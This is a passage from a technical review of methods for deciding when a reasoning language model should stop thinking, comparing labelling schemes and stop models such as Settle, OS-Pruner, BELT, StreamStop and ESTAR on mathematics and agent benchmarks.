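Labelling the checkpoint at token 1,235 "continue" gives up a saving of 338 tokens, since stopping there would return the same correct answer as stopping at 1,573. The argument for this label is that a stop model has to generalize from what the prefix looks like, and at token 1,235 the reasoner is about to change its answer. A model that learns to stop on such reasoning will also stop on provisional answers to other questions, and some of those will be wrong.

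Brown and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B on the same traces with two sets of labels. Labels that required the current answer and all later ones to be correct led to 94.03% accuracy on MATH-500, with 2,406 tokens per response. Labels that required only the current answer to be correct led to 93.12%, with 2,312 tokens. The benefit was small, and it was not consistent when they halved the maximum response length. One reason may be that the two sets of labels rarely differ. In a separate set of MATH-500 traces, only 851 of the 12,013 checkpoints with a correct partial answer (7%) came before a wrong answer.

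Early partial answers are the least reliable, because the cue makes the reasoner answer whether or not it has reached a conclusion. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tried two wordings of the cue on the same prefixes. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% in the final third, so an early checkpoint can be labelled "stop" under one wording and "continue" under the other. Chance matches affect the stability label less than the match label, because the stability label requires every later answer to match as well.

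Looking ahead in the trace also guards against labeling a point "stop" when the answer only seems settled. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* describes reasoners that give the same wrong partial answer for several steps while still exploring the problem. Mo and colleagues had two annotators classify 134 cases in which successive partial answers agreed on a wrong value. The reasoner had settled on that value in 24.6% of them and had not yet converged in 56.7%. The remaining 18.7% came from the format of the forced answer. If the reasoner later corrects such an answer, the stability label is "continue", however often the answer has repeated. The stop model still has to recognize these cases from the prefix.

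Another count from Mo and colleagues shows where the definitions disagree. One rule that waited for 12 matching partial answers made 216 stops on an answer that the trace later abandoned:

- In 155 cases, the trace went on to replace a wrong answer with the correct one. All four labels based on partial answers are continue.
- In 45 cases, it replaced one wrong answer with another. The no-loss label is stop, and the other three are continue.
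- In 16 cases, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The correctness and no-loss labels are stop, while the match and stability labels are continue.

In those last 16 cases, the match and stability labels train a stop model to wait for an error. Both labels are based on the trace's final answer, so they can't reward stopping at a better one.

The arrival label takes the most work to produce. If the final answer is 42, that number may appear dozens of times as an intermediate result, so a simple text search can mark the wrong places. Nagle and colleagues therefore used a language model to search the traces, and had it check that each passage it picked contained the answer and try again if it didn't. They read 30 marked traces from their two hardest test sets and found a real derivation before the marked point in 29.

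They also had a practical reason for labelling every later token stop. With only one stop label among as many as 32,000 tokens, a model could score almost perfectly by never stopping. But the label then stays at stop even if the reasoner changes its answer. In the pie-chart trace, the label is stop while the partial answer is 106, although stopping there would get the question wrong. Nagle and colleagues note the related weakness that the reasoner occasionally gives a different answer from the one it has just derived.

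The no-loss and correctness labels are very different on questions that full reasoning gets wrong. On these questions, the no-loss label is "stop" at every checkpoint, even before the first reasoning token. The correctness label is "continue" wherever the partial answer is wrong, so it trains the stop model to let reasoning continue on questions that the reasoner will never solve.

Dong and colleagues trained LearnStop's classifier on each kind of label and held both versions to a limit of 5% lost questions. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, the no-loss version saved 45.7% of the tokens and the correctness version saved 36.0%. On MMLU-Pro with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they saved 23.9% and 7.6%, respectively. That model gets 40% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong even with full reasoning, so the labels often disagree. With the same Llama model on MATH-500, however,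 the correctness version saved more, at 22.3% compared with 14.9% for the no-loss version.

### Settled wrong answers

The match and stability labels need no answer key, so a developer can create them from ordinary user questions. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give another reason to use the trace's own final answer. A reasoner may never solve some questions, so a rule that waits for a correct answer may never stop, while a rule that waits for the answer to stop changing can still end the reasoning. They trained small classifiers on hidden states with both correctness and match labels. When Nagle and colleagues retrained these classifiers for four other reasoners, the correctness version performed better than the match version.

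Labelling stop points by agreement with the final answer has a drawback, because a settled wrong answer also gets the label "stop". Brown and colleagues consider this desirable, since the remaining tokens in the recorded trace do not correct the answer. That is a good reason to stop, but an operator who reads a high score as confidence that the answer is correct will be misled on the questions the reasoner consistently gets wrong.

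An answer can also look settled only because the trace was cut off. Brown and colleagues capped their training traces at 8,192 tokens, and 45.9% of the traces reached the cap. In those traces, the final answer is the one the reasoner gave when interrupted. A wrong answer that was stable up to that point might have changed later, as some did when Lorup let capped traces continue.

In *Settle*, settled wrong answers were rare. Brown and colleagues relabelled their 40,000 checkpoints with the answer key, marking stop only where the current answer and all later ones were correct. The new labels differed from the stability labels at 689 checkpoints (1.7%), where the answer was wrong and never changed again, so the stability label was stop and the new label was continue. At another 958 checkpoints, the current answer and all later ones were wrong but the answer had not yet settled, so both labels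 were continue.

That 1.7% depends heavily on the questions. Brown and colleagues chose problems of intermediate difficulty, and few of the traces seem to have ended on a wrong answer. The answers were also free-form, so a struggling model could switch between many wrong values. When Brown and colleagues replaced half of the traces with ones from 250 harder problems, the number of differing labels tripled, from 632 to 1,915 of about 39,600 checkpoints.

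The share of checkpoints where the labels differ could be much higher on multiple-choice questions. The two Qwen3 reasoners that Dong and colleagues tested on GPQA-Diamond got about 37% of the questions wrong with full reasoning, and multiple-choice answers tend to change less often. If those wrong answers settled as early as in Lorup's traces, where 59% of the tokens came after the answer settled, the labels would differ at about 0.37 × 0.59, or 22%, of the checkpoints. This rough estimate combines different models and question sets, but it is more than ten times the figure in *Settle*.

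The choice of label made little difference to accuracy on MATH-500. With the original training problems, accuracy was 94.85% for the answer-key labels and 94.66% for the stability labels. With the harder mix, the figures were 94.98% and 94.38%, and the answer-key version used 3% more tokens. Qwen3-4B answers about 95% of MATH-500 correctly, so cases where it settles on a wrong answer can have little effect on this benchmark.

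Wang and colleagues keep the match label but avoid rewarding wrong answers. When a trace ends incorrectly, they add a hint containing the correct answer and let the reasoner continue. They then mark stops where the partial answers match the new final answer, so a prefix that leads to the old wrong answer is no longer an example of where to stop. This requires an answer key, and the reasoner never sees such a hint in real use.

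### Training the reasoner's own stop decision

Brown and colleagues use their labels to train the reasoner itself, through the end-of-reasoning marker it already has. Let pⱼ be the marker's probability at checkpoint *j* and yⱼ the stability label, 1 for stop and 0 for continue. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

stop loss = −Σ [w × yⱼ × log pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) × log(1 − pⱼ)], over the labelled checkpoints

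reference penalty = λ × Σ KL(original reasoner, trained reasoner), over all other positions

The stop loss raises the marker's probability where the label is stop and lowers it where the label is continue. The weight *w* sets the cost of a missed stop relative to a premature one, and the main experiments use 0.10. Suppose that among checkpoints that look alike to the reasoner, a share *q* have the label stop. The stop loss alone is then lowest at

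p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With *w* at 0.10, the best marker probability is about 9% if half of these checkpoints are stops, 47% if nine in ten are, and 91% if 99 in 100 are. The reasoner therefore learns to stop readily only when the answer is very likely to be stable.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained reasoner's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. Without the reference penalty, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0.03%. Of 6,000 responses, 5,995 contained no final answer that the grading software could extract, and the faults included endlessly repeated markers. The stop loss covers only one token's probability at a few dozen positions per trace, so it does nothing to preserve the reasoner's ability to write an answer. A small penalty was enough to keep accuracy between 93.0% and 94.0%, with λ between 0.05 and 0.40 and *w* at 0.25, although higher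 values of λ produced longer responses.

Training took 56 minutes on one GPU. The reasoner then generates text normally, with no stop model and no partial answers. The results below are for MATH-500 with a limit of 16,384 tokens, averaged over three runs. A response that has not finished reasoning by the limit counts as wrong.

| Method, all with Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
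| Original reasoner | 93.89% | 4,828 |
| Settle, w = 0.10 | 94.38% | 2,904 |
| Settle, w = 0.25 | 93.61% | 2,355 |
| Imitation of traces cut at the first stable answer | 87.45% | 2,345 |
| LSTM stop model trained on the same labels | 90.53% | 4,038 |
| DEER, with up to 100 checks | 94.81% | 3,153 |

Settle's accuracy is higher than the original reasoner's here partly because more of its responses finish in time. When Brown and colleagues made the unfinished responses give an answer too, Settle used 40% fewer tokens and scored 94.73%, about half a point below the original reasoner's 95.23%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1.27 points to a gain of 0.27, so the true loss on questions like these could be zero.

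The imitation row uses the same traces and stability labels. Brown and colleagues cut each trace at its first stable answer and trained the reasoner to reproduce the shortened text. The resulting reasoner was 6.16 points less accurate than Settle with *w* at 0.25, at almost the same length. Adding a strong reference penalty raised imitation's accuracy to 92.96%, but also increased its length to 3,884 tokens. Training on the labels as decisions worked better than using them to shorten traces for imitation.

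After training, the marker's probability also helped predict whether a correct partial answer would stay correct. Brown and colleagues compared pairs of checkpoints at the same token count. Both checkpoints in a pair had correct partial answers, but one answer stayed correct to the end and the other later changed to a wrong one. The trained reasoner assigned the higher marker probability to the lasting answer in about 70% of pairs. The original reasoner did so in about half, which is no better than chance.

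A control with randomly shuffled labels still reached 86.75% accuracy with just 1,296 tokens, which suggests that good timing is only part of the explanation. The comparison isn't exact, because the control used different traces and pushed harder toward stopping. But accuracy on MATH-500 evidently stays high even with a lot of badly timed stopping, perhaps because the reasoner can still work through the problem in its written answer after the marker.

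Results from one small model on one benchmark show that a reasoner can learn these labels and that the training method matters, because the comparison with imitation keeps the traces and labels fixed. They don't show how a 40% saving in tokens would affect accuracy elsewhere. With the same *w*, Settle saved between 13% and 49% of the tokens on five other question sets, and the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 3.8 points on OlympiadBench (competition problems) to a loss of 3.7 points on Minerva (quantitative science problems). On MATH-500, two reasoners from outside the Qwen3 family each saved about a third of their tokens and lost nearly two points of accuracy.

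The drop in accuracy was larger still on 128 difficult problems that Brown and colleagues set aside for choosing *w*. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 85.55% to 80.47% with *w* at 0.10. Lowering *w* to 0.025 brought it back to 84.57%, but that setting saved only 10% of the tokens on MATH-500. The half-point drop applies to questions that the reasoner nearly always gets right.

### The same labels in a separate model

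The LSTM in the table follows the design of Liu and Wang. Settle with *w* at 0.10 was 3.85 points more accurate than the LSTM and used 28.1% fewer tokens. Taken alone, this result suggests building the stopping decision into the reasoner.

The LSTM and Settle share labels, but other differences make the comparison less even. Brown and colleagues trained the LSTM at paragraph breaks and before words such as "Wait", but in the test they had it decide every 128 tokens whether to stop, often in the middle of a sentence. After it stopped the reasoning, the reasoner had at most 256 tokens for its answer, while Settle's answers had no separate limit. The LSTM also reads only the last layer of a fixed reasoner, whereas Settle can adjust the attention weights in every layer.

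The LSTM's results also varied widely between training runs. Its three runs scored 87.75%, 91.37% and 92.47%, while Settle's were all within one percentage point of each other. A thousand traces from 50 problems may be too few to train a network that starts with no knowledge of language. Even the LSTM's best run was less accurate than any of Settle's, and it used 4,392 tokens.

DEER, a rule from Yang and colleagues, is stronger evidence than the LSTM for keeping the stop decision outside the reasoner. It also leaves the reasoner unchanged, and it stops when the reasoner is confident in a trial answer. DEER was slightly more accurate than Settle with *w* at 0.10 and used 9% more tokens, counting those for the trial answers. A decision made outside the reasoner can therefore come close to Settle on this benchmark. The LSTM's poor result is evidence against a small network with little training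 data, but Brown and colleagues did not test a larger stop model such as TERMINATOR.

Settle has a clearer advantage in speed. On 100 mathematics problems in batches of 32, Settle took 302 seconds, the original reasoner took 324 and DEER took 521. Settle reduced the original's time by only 7%, far less than it reduced tokens, but DEER's interruptions made it slower than not stopping early.

A new value of *w* requires another training run, unlike a new threshold for a separate stop model. Brown and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the marker's probability, using a reasoner trained on answer-key labels. On another set of 500 mathematics problems, its accuracy was 94.67%, compared with 96.33% for the original reasoner. Training with Settle produces a small set of added weights, which Brown and colleagues merge into the reasoner. An operator could instead store them separately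 and leave them out for questions where the full reasoning is worthwhile.

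## Training the stop decision directly on its expected outcome

Stop and continue labels don't account for how many more tokens the model would use if it continued. An engineer accounts for that later by choosing a threshold or a weight such as the *w* in *Settle*. A stop model can instead train on the outcome score, with a penalty for token use included, and learn to stop when stopping has a higher expected score than continuing. Probability theorists call this an *optimal stopping* problem. A homeowner selling a house faces one when deciding whether to accept an offer or wait for a better one that may not come.

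### The value of waiting

For a question with an answer key, the simplest outcome score is

score = correctness − λ × reasoning tokens

where correctness is 1 or 0 and λ is the price of one token. With λ at 1/5,000, 5,000 tokens cost as much as a correct answer is worth, and the ages example scores as follows.

| Tokens at the stop | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 | 1,060 (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
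| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Score | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Stopping at 512 tokens scores best. Full reasoning gives the same answer but scores 0.11 lower, and stopping at 256 tokens scores slightly lower than not reasoning at all.

This ranking uses the answer key and the whole trace, neither of which a stop model has at token 256. Since sampling is random, the same 256 tokens could lead to 109 soon, much later or never. If the reasoner never solves a question, the best stop is at zero tokens, because every token lowers the score.

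A stop model can estimate the average score over the ways the trace might continue. The value of stopping now is the chance that the current partial answer is correct, minus a penalty for the tokens used so far. The value of continuing is the expected score if the reasoner writes on to the next checkpoint and the stop model makes the best choice it can there and at every later checkpoint. The *value of waiting* is the value of continuing minus the value of stopping, and the best policy continues whenever this difference is positive.

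The value of continuing depends on later choices, so the calculation starts at the last checkpoint and works back, a method called *backward induction*. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and each stretch of reasoning between checkpoints subtracts 0.05 from the score. A trace has three checkpoints, and the chance of a correct answer is 40% at the first, 40% at the second and 70% at the third. The reasoning has to end at the third checkpoint, which is worth 0.70. At the second, stopping is worth 0.40 and continuing is worth 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, so continuing is better. At the first, stopping is worth 0.40 and continuing is worth 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60, a gain of 0.20. A rule based only on the next checkpoint would stop at the first, because the chance of a correct answer is no higher at the second.

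In real reasoning, each prefix has many possible continuations, and the calculation averages over them. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, write the result as a Bellman equation, in which the value V of a prefix depends on the values of the longer prefixes that may follow it:

V(prefix) = max { chance the current answer is correct, average of [V(longer prefix) − λ × tokens added] }

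Tokens already written don't affect the decision, since their penalty is the same whether the model stops or continues. With a penalty of 1/5,000 per token, another 128 tokens lower the score by 0.026, so they are worth writing if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.6 percentage points.

*State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) uses the same two values to show why a static budget is suboptimal. If the value of waiting is positive for some prefixes and negative for others at the same step, a rule that stops all of them or continues all of them makes the wrong choice for some.

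### Equal confidence, different prospects

A confidence threshold uses only the chance that the current answer is correct, not the expected value of continuing. Suppose two prefixes each have a 70% chance of a correct answer now, and continuing carries a penalty of 0.05. If continuing raises the chance to 80% for the first prefix, it is worth 0.75 and the reasoner should continue. If it raises the chance only to 72% for the second, it is worth 0.67 and the reasoner should stop. A threshold of 70% or lower stops both, and a higher threshold continues both. If the two prefixes are equally common, the right decisions average 0.725, always continuing averages 0.71 and always stopping averages 0.70.

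Ehab and colleagues prove that the loss can be much larger, even with perfect knowledge of the chance that the current answer is correct. Their construction has two equally common kinds of prefix with the same low chance, say 1%. For one kind, a single further token makes the answer certainly correct. For the other, the reasoner writes 5,000 more tokens and still gets the answer wrong. With a penalty of 1/5,000 per token, continuing only the first kind averages 0.505. A threshold on the chance of being correct treats both kinds alike, so it averages 0.01 if it stops both and just below zero if it continues both. The best policy scores about 50 times as much as the best threshold, and lowering the 1% can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

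This is a worst case, and real traces rarely go from near-hopeless to certain in one token. The argument also requires that the stop model can tell the two kinds of prefix apart. If it can't, it has to treat them alike, as the threshold does, and it does no better.

### Computing the expected score exactly

A stop model with adjustable weights gives each checkpoint *t* a probability pₜ of stopping there, provided the reasoning has got that far. The chance qₜ that it first stops at *t* is the product from PonderNet, pₜ × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₜ₋₁). At the last checkpoint the stop probability is 1, so the chances add up to 1. The expected score of the stop model on one trace is then

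J = q₁ × score₁ + q₂ × score₂ + … + q_T × score_T

where *T* is the last checkpoint.

Take the ages example with checkpoints at 256, 512 and 1,060 tokens, and suppose the stop probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The chances of stopping at the three points are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and J is 0.2 × (−0.05) + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.79, or about 0.66. Training adjusts the weights to raise J, and differentiating the sum shows how strongly each stop probability affects it:

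effect of pₜ on J = chance of reaching *t* × (score of stopping at *t* − expected score of continuing)

At 256 tokens the effect is 1 × (−0.05 − 0.84) = −0.89, and at 512 it is 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.79) = 0.09. A small change in the stop probability therefore changes the expected outcome about ten times as much at 256 as at 512. The difference in brackets is the value of waiting with its sign reversed, except that the value of continuing is calculated from the stop model's current choices instead of the best possible ones.

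The stop model doesn't change what the reasoner writes, so one recorded trace with a partial answer at every checkpoint is enough to score every possible stop. Software can therefore compute the whole sum over possible stops without sampling any. The same recordings work for every training step and every penalty on reasoning length.

If the stop model were trained on a single trace, it would learn to stop at the point that turned out best in hindsight. But across thousands of traces, similar-looking prefixes end in different ways, and the model has to give them similar stopping probabilities. Training on many traces therefore averages over the possible continuations.

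### OS-Pruner

Ehab and colleagues trained their stop model, OS-Pruner, on this sum. It consists of a fine-tuned copy of the reasoner's last two layers and a small output unit that gives the stop probability. It runs only at the end of a paragraph, and the reasoner stays frozen. The training data came from about 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems. Ehab and colleagues forced and graded an answer after every paragraph of every trace, which took about four days on four GPUs for the largest set of traces. They left out traces that hadn't finished within 15,000 tokens, so the training data included few of the cases where giving up early helps most.

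With a low penalty per token, training from scratch got stuck on a policy that almost never stopped, so Ehab and colleagues started with a fairly high penalty and lowered it in stages.

They compared OS-Pruner with a classifier that predicts whether the current answer is correct, one that predicts whether it is stable, and the verifier from *FlashThink* with its last two layers fine-tuned. Both classifiers had OS-Pruner's architecture, so comparing them with it mainly tests the training objective. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives accuracy and reasoning tokens, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. Each row uses one setting throughout.

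| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 88.7%, 1,219 | 77.4%, 3,377 | 48.0%, 9,873 |
| Correctness classifier, threshold 0.80 | 88.2%, 852 | 77.7%, 2,786 | 46.0%, 9,438 |
| Stability classifier, threshold 0.85 | 87.7%, 786 | 77.2%, 2,681 | 46.9%, 9,338 |
| FlashThink verifier, threshold 0.90 | 87.6%, 528 | 77.2%, 2,198 | 45.3%, 8,602 |
| OS-Pruner, λ = 0.00001 | 88.3%, 563 | 81.0%, 1,887 | 45.7%, 8,561 |
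| OS-Pruner, λ = 0.00005 | 88.0%, 496 | 80.1%, 1,593 | 41.2%, 6,412 |

OS-Pruner clearly beats the two classifiers on GSM8K and MATH-500. Its lead over the FlashThink verifier is smaller, and the two are almost level on AIME. They are also almost level on MATH-500 with gpt-oss-20b, which already produces short traces. There, OS-Pruner reaches 91.7% accuracy with 916 tokens, and the verifier reaches 91.9% with 915.

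For each test set, Ehab and colleagues highlight the setting with the best combined score for accuracy and length. Their 59.3% saving on GSM8K comes from the policy in the last row of the table, while their saving of only 6.9% on AIME comes from a different policy, trained with a token penalty of zero. They nevertheless describe the smaller saving as the same policy being more cautious on hard problems. On AIME, the policy in the last row saves 35.1% and loses 6.8 points of accuracy. This is a good trade by its own score, since at its token penalty the 3,461 tokens it saves count for as much as 17 points of accuracy. An operator who would rather keep the accuracy has to set a lower penalty.

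OS-Pruner's accuracy gain on MATH-500 should also be interpreted cautiously, because the method of collecting answers lowers the baseline. The software makes the reasoner box its answer without further working, but many MATH-500 answers are expressions that the reasoner often works out only in the answer section. Full reasoning scored 77.4% with this method and 91.8% when the reasoner could write its answer freely. With freely written answers, OS-Pruner at λ = 0.00005 scored 88.3% on MATH-500 and saved 43.6% of all tokens. On GSM8K it saved 51.9%, but accuracy fell from 90.6% to 85.0%.

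If the answer's length isn't limited, the reasoner can also keep reasoning there after a stop. At the highest penalty on reasoning length, OS-Pruner cut the average reasoning on AIME to about 3,600 tokens, but the reasoner then wrote about 5,200 tokens in the answer section. The expected score that OS-Pruner maximizes assumes a stop ends the reasoning. With this reasoner, that is true only if the software forces a short answer, whereas gpt-oss-20b mostly stopped reasoning after a stop.

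### Learning the outcomes before the policy

The training objective explains the difficulty with low penalties on further reasoning. The network converts an unbounded number into a stop probability p between 0 and 1, and this step multiplies the effect of any correction by p × (1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. A stop model that almost never stops therefore receives almost no correction, however wrong it is. A model that almost always stops immediately has the same problem, and it also learns little about later checkpoints because it rarely reaches them.

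Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, saw both kinds of collapse when they trained a small, randomly initialized network directly on the expected score. Some runs never stopped and others always did. Their method, BELT, avoids this by training the network to predict outcomes first. At each checkpoint it estimates four probabilities:

- *Now*: the current answer is correct.
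- *End*: the answer after full reasoning will be correct.
- *Later*: at least one later answer will be correct.
- *Same*: the current answer matches the one after full reasoning.

None of these depends on the price of tokens or on what the stop model currently does, so a wrong prediction always produces a strong correction. Ni and colleagues then freeze the network and fit a linear rule to its output by maximizing the expected score. The fitting runs on an ordinary processor, and when the token price changes, they only need to refit the rule or shift its threshold.

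BELT also directly tests the argument against confidence thresholds. When a one-point loss of accuracy is allowed, a linear rule on BELT's learned features saves 9 to 17 percentage points more tokens than one that uses only *Now* and the length of the prefix. Estimating what further reasoning will bring evidently helps. When the penalty on tokens is high, the fitted rule on the four probabilities stops where *End* is low relative to *Now*, which is where finishing the trace would add little.

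Ni and colleagues trained OS-Pruner on the same two reasoners. On five sets of mathematics problems from outside the training sources, with a one-point loss allowed, BELT saved 46.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's tokens and OS-Pruner saved 45.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, BELT saved 54.1% and OS-Pruner 49.9%. OS-Pruner needed five separately trained models to cover the range of trade-offs between score and tokens, and for OLMo these took about 55 times as many GPU-hours as BELT's single network. A single OS-Pruner model with adjustable thresholds saved 36.9% on Qwen and 47.5% on OLMo. Training directly on the expected score can therefore work about as well as learning the outcomes first, but it takes far more compute if an operator wants several trade-offs.

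### Stopping an agent's reasoning before each action

The same sum can also train a stop model where no answer key exists. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, applied it to agents, language models that reason before each of many actions in an environment. Their stop model, StreamStop, receives the reasoning in chunks of 16 tokens. After each chunk it either waits or stops, and after a stop the reasoner chooses an action from the prefix alone. The return for stopping at checkpoint *t* is

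return = γᵗ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the action is valid and matches the one the reasoner chose after full reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The discount γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, an action that agrees after 100 chunks (1,600 tokens) scores 0.37, and waiting for one more chunk is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of agreement by at least about 1% of its current level.

A discount and a per-token penalty lead to different behavior on questions that the reasoner will never solve. With a per-token penalty, the best response is to stop at once. StreamStop's discounted return is always positive for waiting until the end, because the action after full reasoning agrees with itself. The return therefore provides no incentive to cut short reasoning that leads to a bad action.

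StreamStop keeps both the reasoning model and a small reader model, Qwen3-1.7B, frozen. The reader processes the task and the reasoning so far, and a stop unit with 263,330 weights learns from the reader's hidden states. Because the reader needs only text, StreamStop doesn't depend on the reasoning model's internals. The stop unit also takes γ as an input, and training varies γ at random, so an operator can choose from a range of trade-offs by changing γ, without retraining.

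Oh and Lee recorded 123,819 stretches of reasoning and had the reasoning models choose an action after each of about 2.1 million prefixes of these stretches. The agents worked in WebShop, a simulated store where they must buy a product that fits a request, and in ScienceWorld, a text game with science tasks. Oh and Lee trained only on decisions from successful episodes. The table shows the share of successful test episodes and the reasoning tokens per episode. The fixed budget was chosen to match StreamStop's token use on validation data. EAT-proxy stops when a small external model's uncertainty settles, and Dynasor-CoT stops when three trial actions in a row agree.

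| Method | WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | WebShop, Nemotron-3-Nano | ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 43.0%, 5,945 | 34.5%, 5,374 | 52.1%, 45,380 | 47.1%, 10,980 |
| No reasoning | 13.2%, 0 | 18.3%, 0 | 32.0%, 0 | 39.9%, 0 |
| Fixed budget | 35.7%, 2,119 | 32.5%, 1,599 | 50.1%, 12,562 | 45.4%, 6,500 |
| EAT-proxy | 33.2%, 2,369 | 29.5%, 2,035 | 48.8%, 15,095 | 49.2%, 8,596 |
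| Dynasor-CoT | 31.7%, 2,082 | 36.2%, 2,338 | 48.1%, 17,868 | 44.6%, 7,718 |
| StreamStop, γ = 0.99 | 42.8%, 3,464 | 36.3%, 3,263 | 49.2%, 21,665 | 46.1%, 8,977 |

StreamStop works best on WebShop with Qwen3.8-27B, where it uses 42% fewer tokens than full reasoning and succeeds about as often. The comparison with the fixed budget in the table is uneven because StreamStop used 420 tokens per decision in the test, but only about 210 on validation data. A larger fixed budget, averaging 3,348 tokens per episode, reached a success rate of 39.0%, still 3.8 points below StreamStop. On ScienceWorld with the same reasoner, the fixed budget did slightly better than StreamStop while using about 40% fewer tokens. Most of these success rates vary by two to five points between runs, so the small differences mean little.

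Like the match label, agreement measures how well an early stop preserves the reasoner's usual behavior, whether or not that behavior is good. It also gives no credit for a different action that would work equally well. On WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B fails in 57% of episodes even with full reasoning, so many of its reference actions in ordinary use do not lead to success. Restricting the training data to successful episodes reduces this problem, but those episodes may not include the situations an agent reaches after an early stop changes its actions.

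A stopping method can agree with full reasoning on nearly every decision and still often differ from it somewhere in an episode. On validation decisions from WebShop with Qwen3.8-27B, StreamStop agreed with full reasoning 98.0% of the time, and a fixed budget of the same size agreed 95.8% of the time. If decisions are independent, the chance of agreeing on all eight decisions, roughly the length of an episode, is about 85% for StreamStop and 71% for the fixed budget. On ScienceWorld with the same reasoner, the two methods' agreement rates on single decisions differed by only 0.7 points, which is consistent with StreamStop's failure to beat the fixed budget there.

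The Gemini results use written plans as a stand-in for the model's own reasoning, which Google's interface doesn't reveal. Oh and Lee switched that reasoning off and had Gemini write out a plan instead. They also generated each plan in full before choosing where to cut it, so the experiment itself saved no tokens. The token counts show what StreamStop could save if a provider let users cancel a response midway.

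### ESTAR: a reasoner that proposes its own stops

OS-Pruner and StreamStop do not modify the reasoner. ESTAR, by Wang and colleagues, begins the same way and then trains the reasoner as well, in three stages.

The first stage is ESTAR-LITE, a separate classifier made of decision trees. It uses features of the partial answers, such as how often the leading answer has changed and whether the reasoner's confidence is still rising. It is trained on match labels and stops the reasoning when its score reaches 0.9.

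The second stage trains the reasoner to mark possible stopping points, so that the classifier doesn't have to run at regular intervals. Wang and colleagues split traces into sentences, insert a special stop token after up to five of the sentences where the partial answer already matches the final one, and fine-tune the reasoner on the edited traces.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The reasoner writes a trace containing stop tokens, and the software forces an answer at each one. It then cuts the trace at the earliest stop token that yields the correct answer. Half of the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, a quarter on proper format, and a quarter on how early the accepted stop comes. After training, there is no answer key, so the classifier checks each stop the reasoner proposes, and the reasoning ends only when the classifier accepts one.

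The table shows averages over MATH-500, AIME 2025 and two sets of medical questions, all with Qwen3-8B. The second row shows results for the same reasoner after ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several responses to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.7% | 3,727 |
| Trained with GRPO | 74.9% | 4,799 |
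| Original with ESTAR-LITE | 73.3% | 1,508 |
| After the second stage | 73.6% | 1,787 |
| Full ESTAR | 74.2% | 1,290 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize a 73% saving, from 4,799 tokens to 1,290, measured against a reasoner that GRPO had made wordier. Compared with the original reasoner, the saving is 65%. Most of it comes from the separate classifier, which reduces the count to 1,508 tokens without changing the reasoner. The later stages remove another 218 tokens and raise accuracy by about a point.

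Without MATH-500, this last reduction would be an increase. The average on MATH-500 fell from 2,019 tokens with the classifier to 635 with full ESTAR, while on AIME it rose from 3,045 to 3,788. The reasoner had already seen the MATH-500 questions, because the second stage trained on traces from them. The extra accuracy comes almost entirely from AIME, where ESTAR solved one more of the 30 problems than the classifier. The evidence that training the reasoner improves on the classifier is therefore weak.

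### Credit for stopping and credit for reasoning

When training changes the reasoner's own weights, a reward for a good stop also changes how it reasons. *S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) shows how this happens. The reasoner writes one full trace, and the software forces an answer at eight random points. The earliest correct answer earns a reward of 1, the next correct one 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, while wrong answers earn 0. Each response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

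The seven partial answers of the ages example and its full trace would form the following group.

| Tokens at the stop | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 | 1,060 (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Advantage | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.11 |

Dai and colleagues apply a response's advantage to every token in it. The full trace ends with the correct answer, but its advantage is negative, so the update makes all its tokens less likely, including those that led to 109. The first 256 tokens appear both in the response that stopped at 256, which lowers their probability, and in the one that stopped at 512, which raises it. Over many traces, useful steps should become more likely overall because they appear in more of the rewarded responses. But the update cannot distinguish a wrong step from a stop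 that came too early or too late. With a frozen reasoner, the same eight outcomes would change only the stop probabilities.

This mixing also makes the results harder to interpret. On five test sets with the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, S-GRPO raised average accuracy from 70.0% to 76.1% and cut tokens from 9,147 to 3,556. GRPO with no reward for brevity reached 76.0% with 9,248 tokens. Almost all of the accuracy gain thus comes from reinforcement learning in general, while the early exits shorten the traces.

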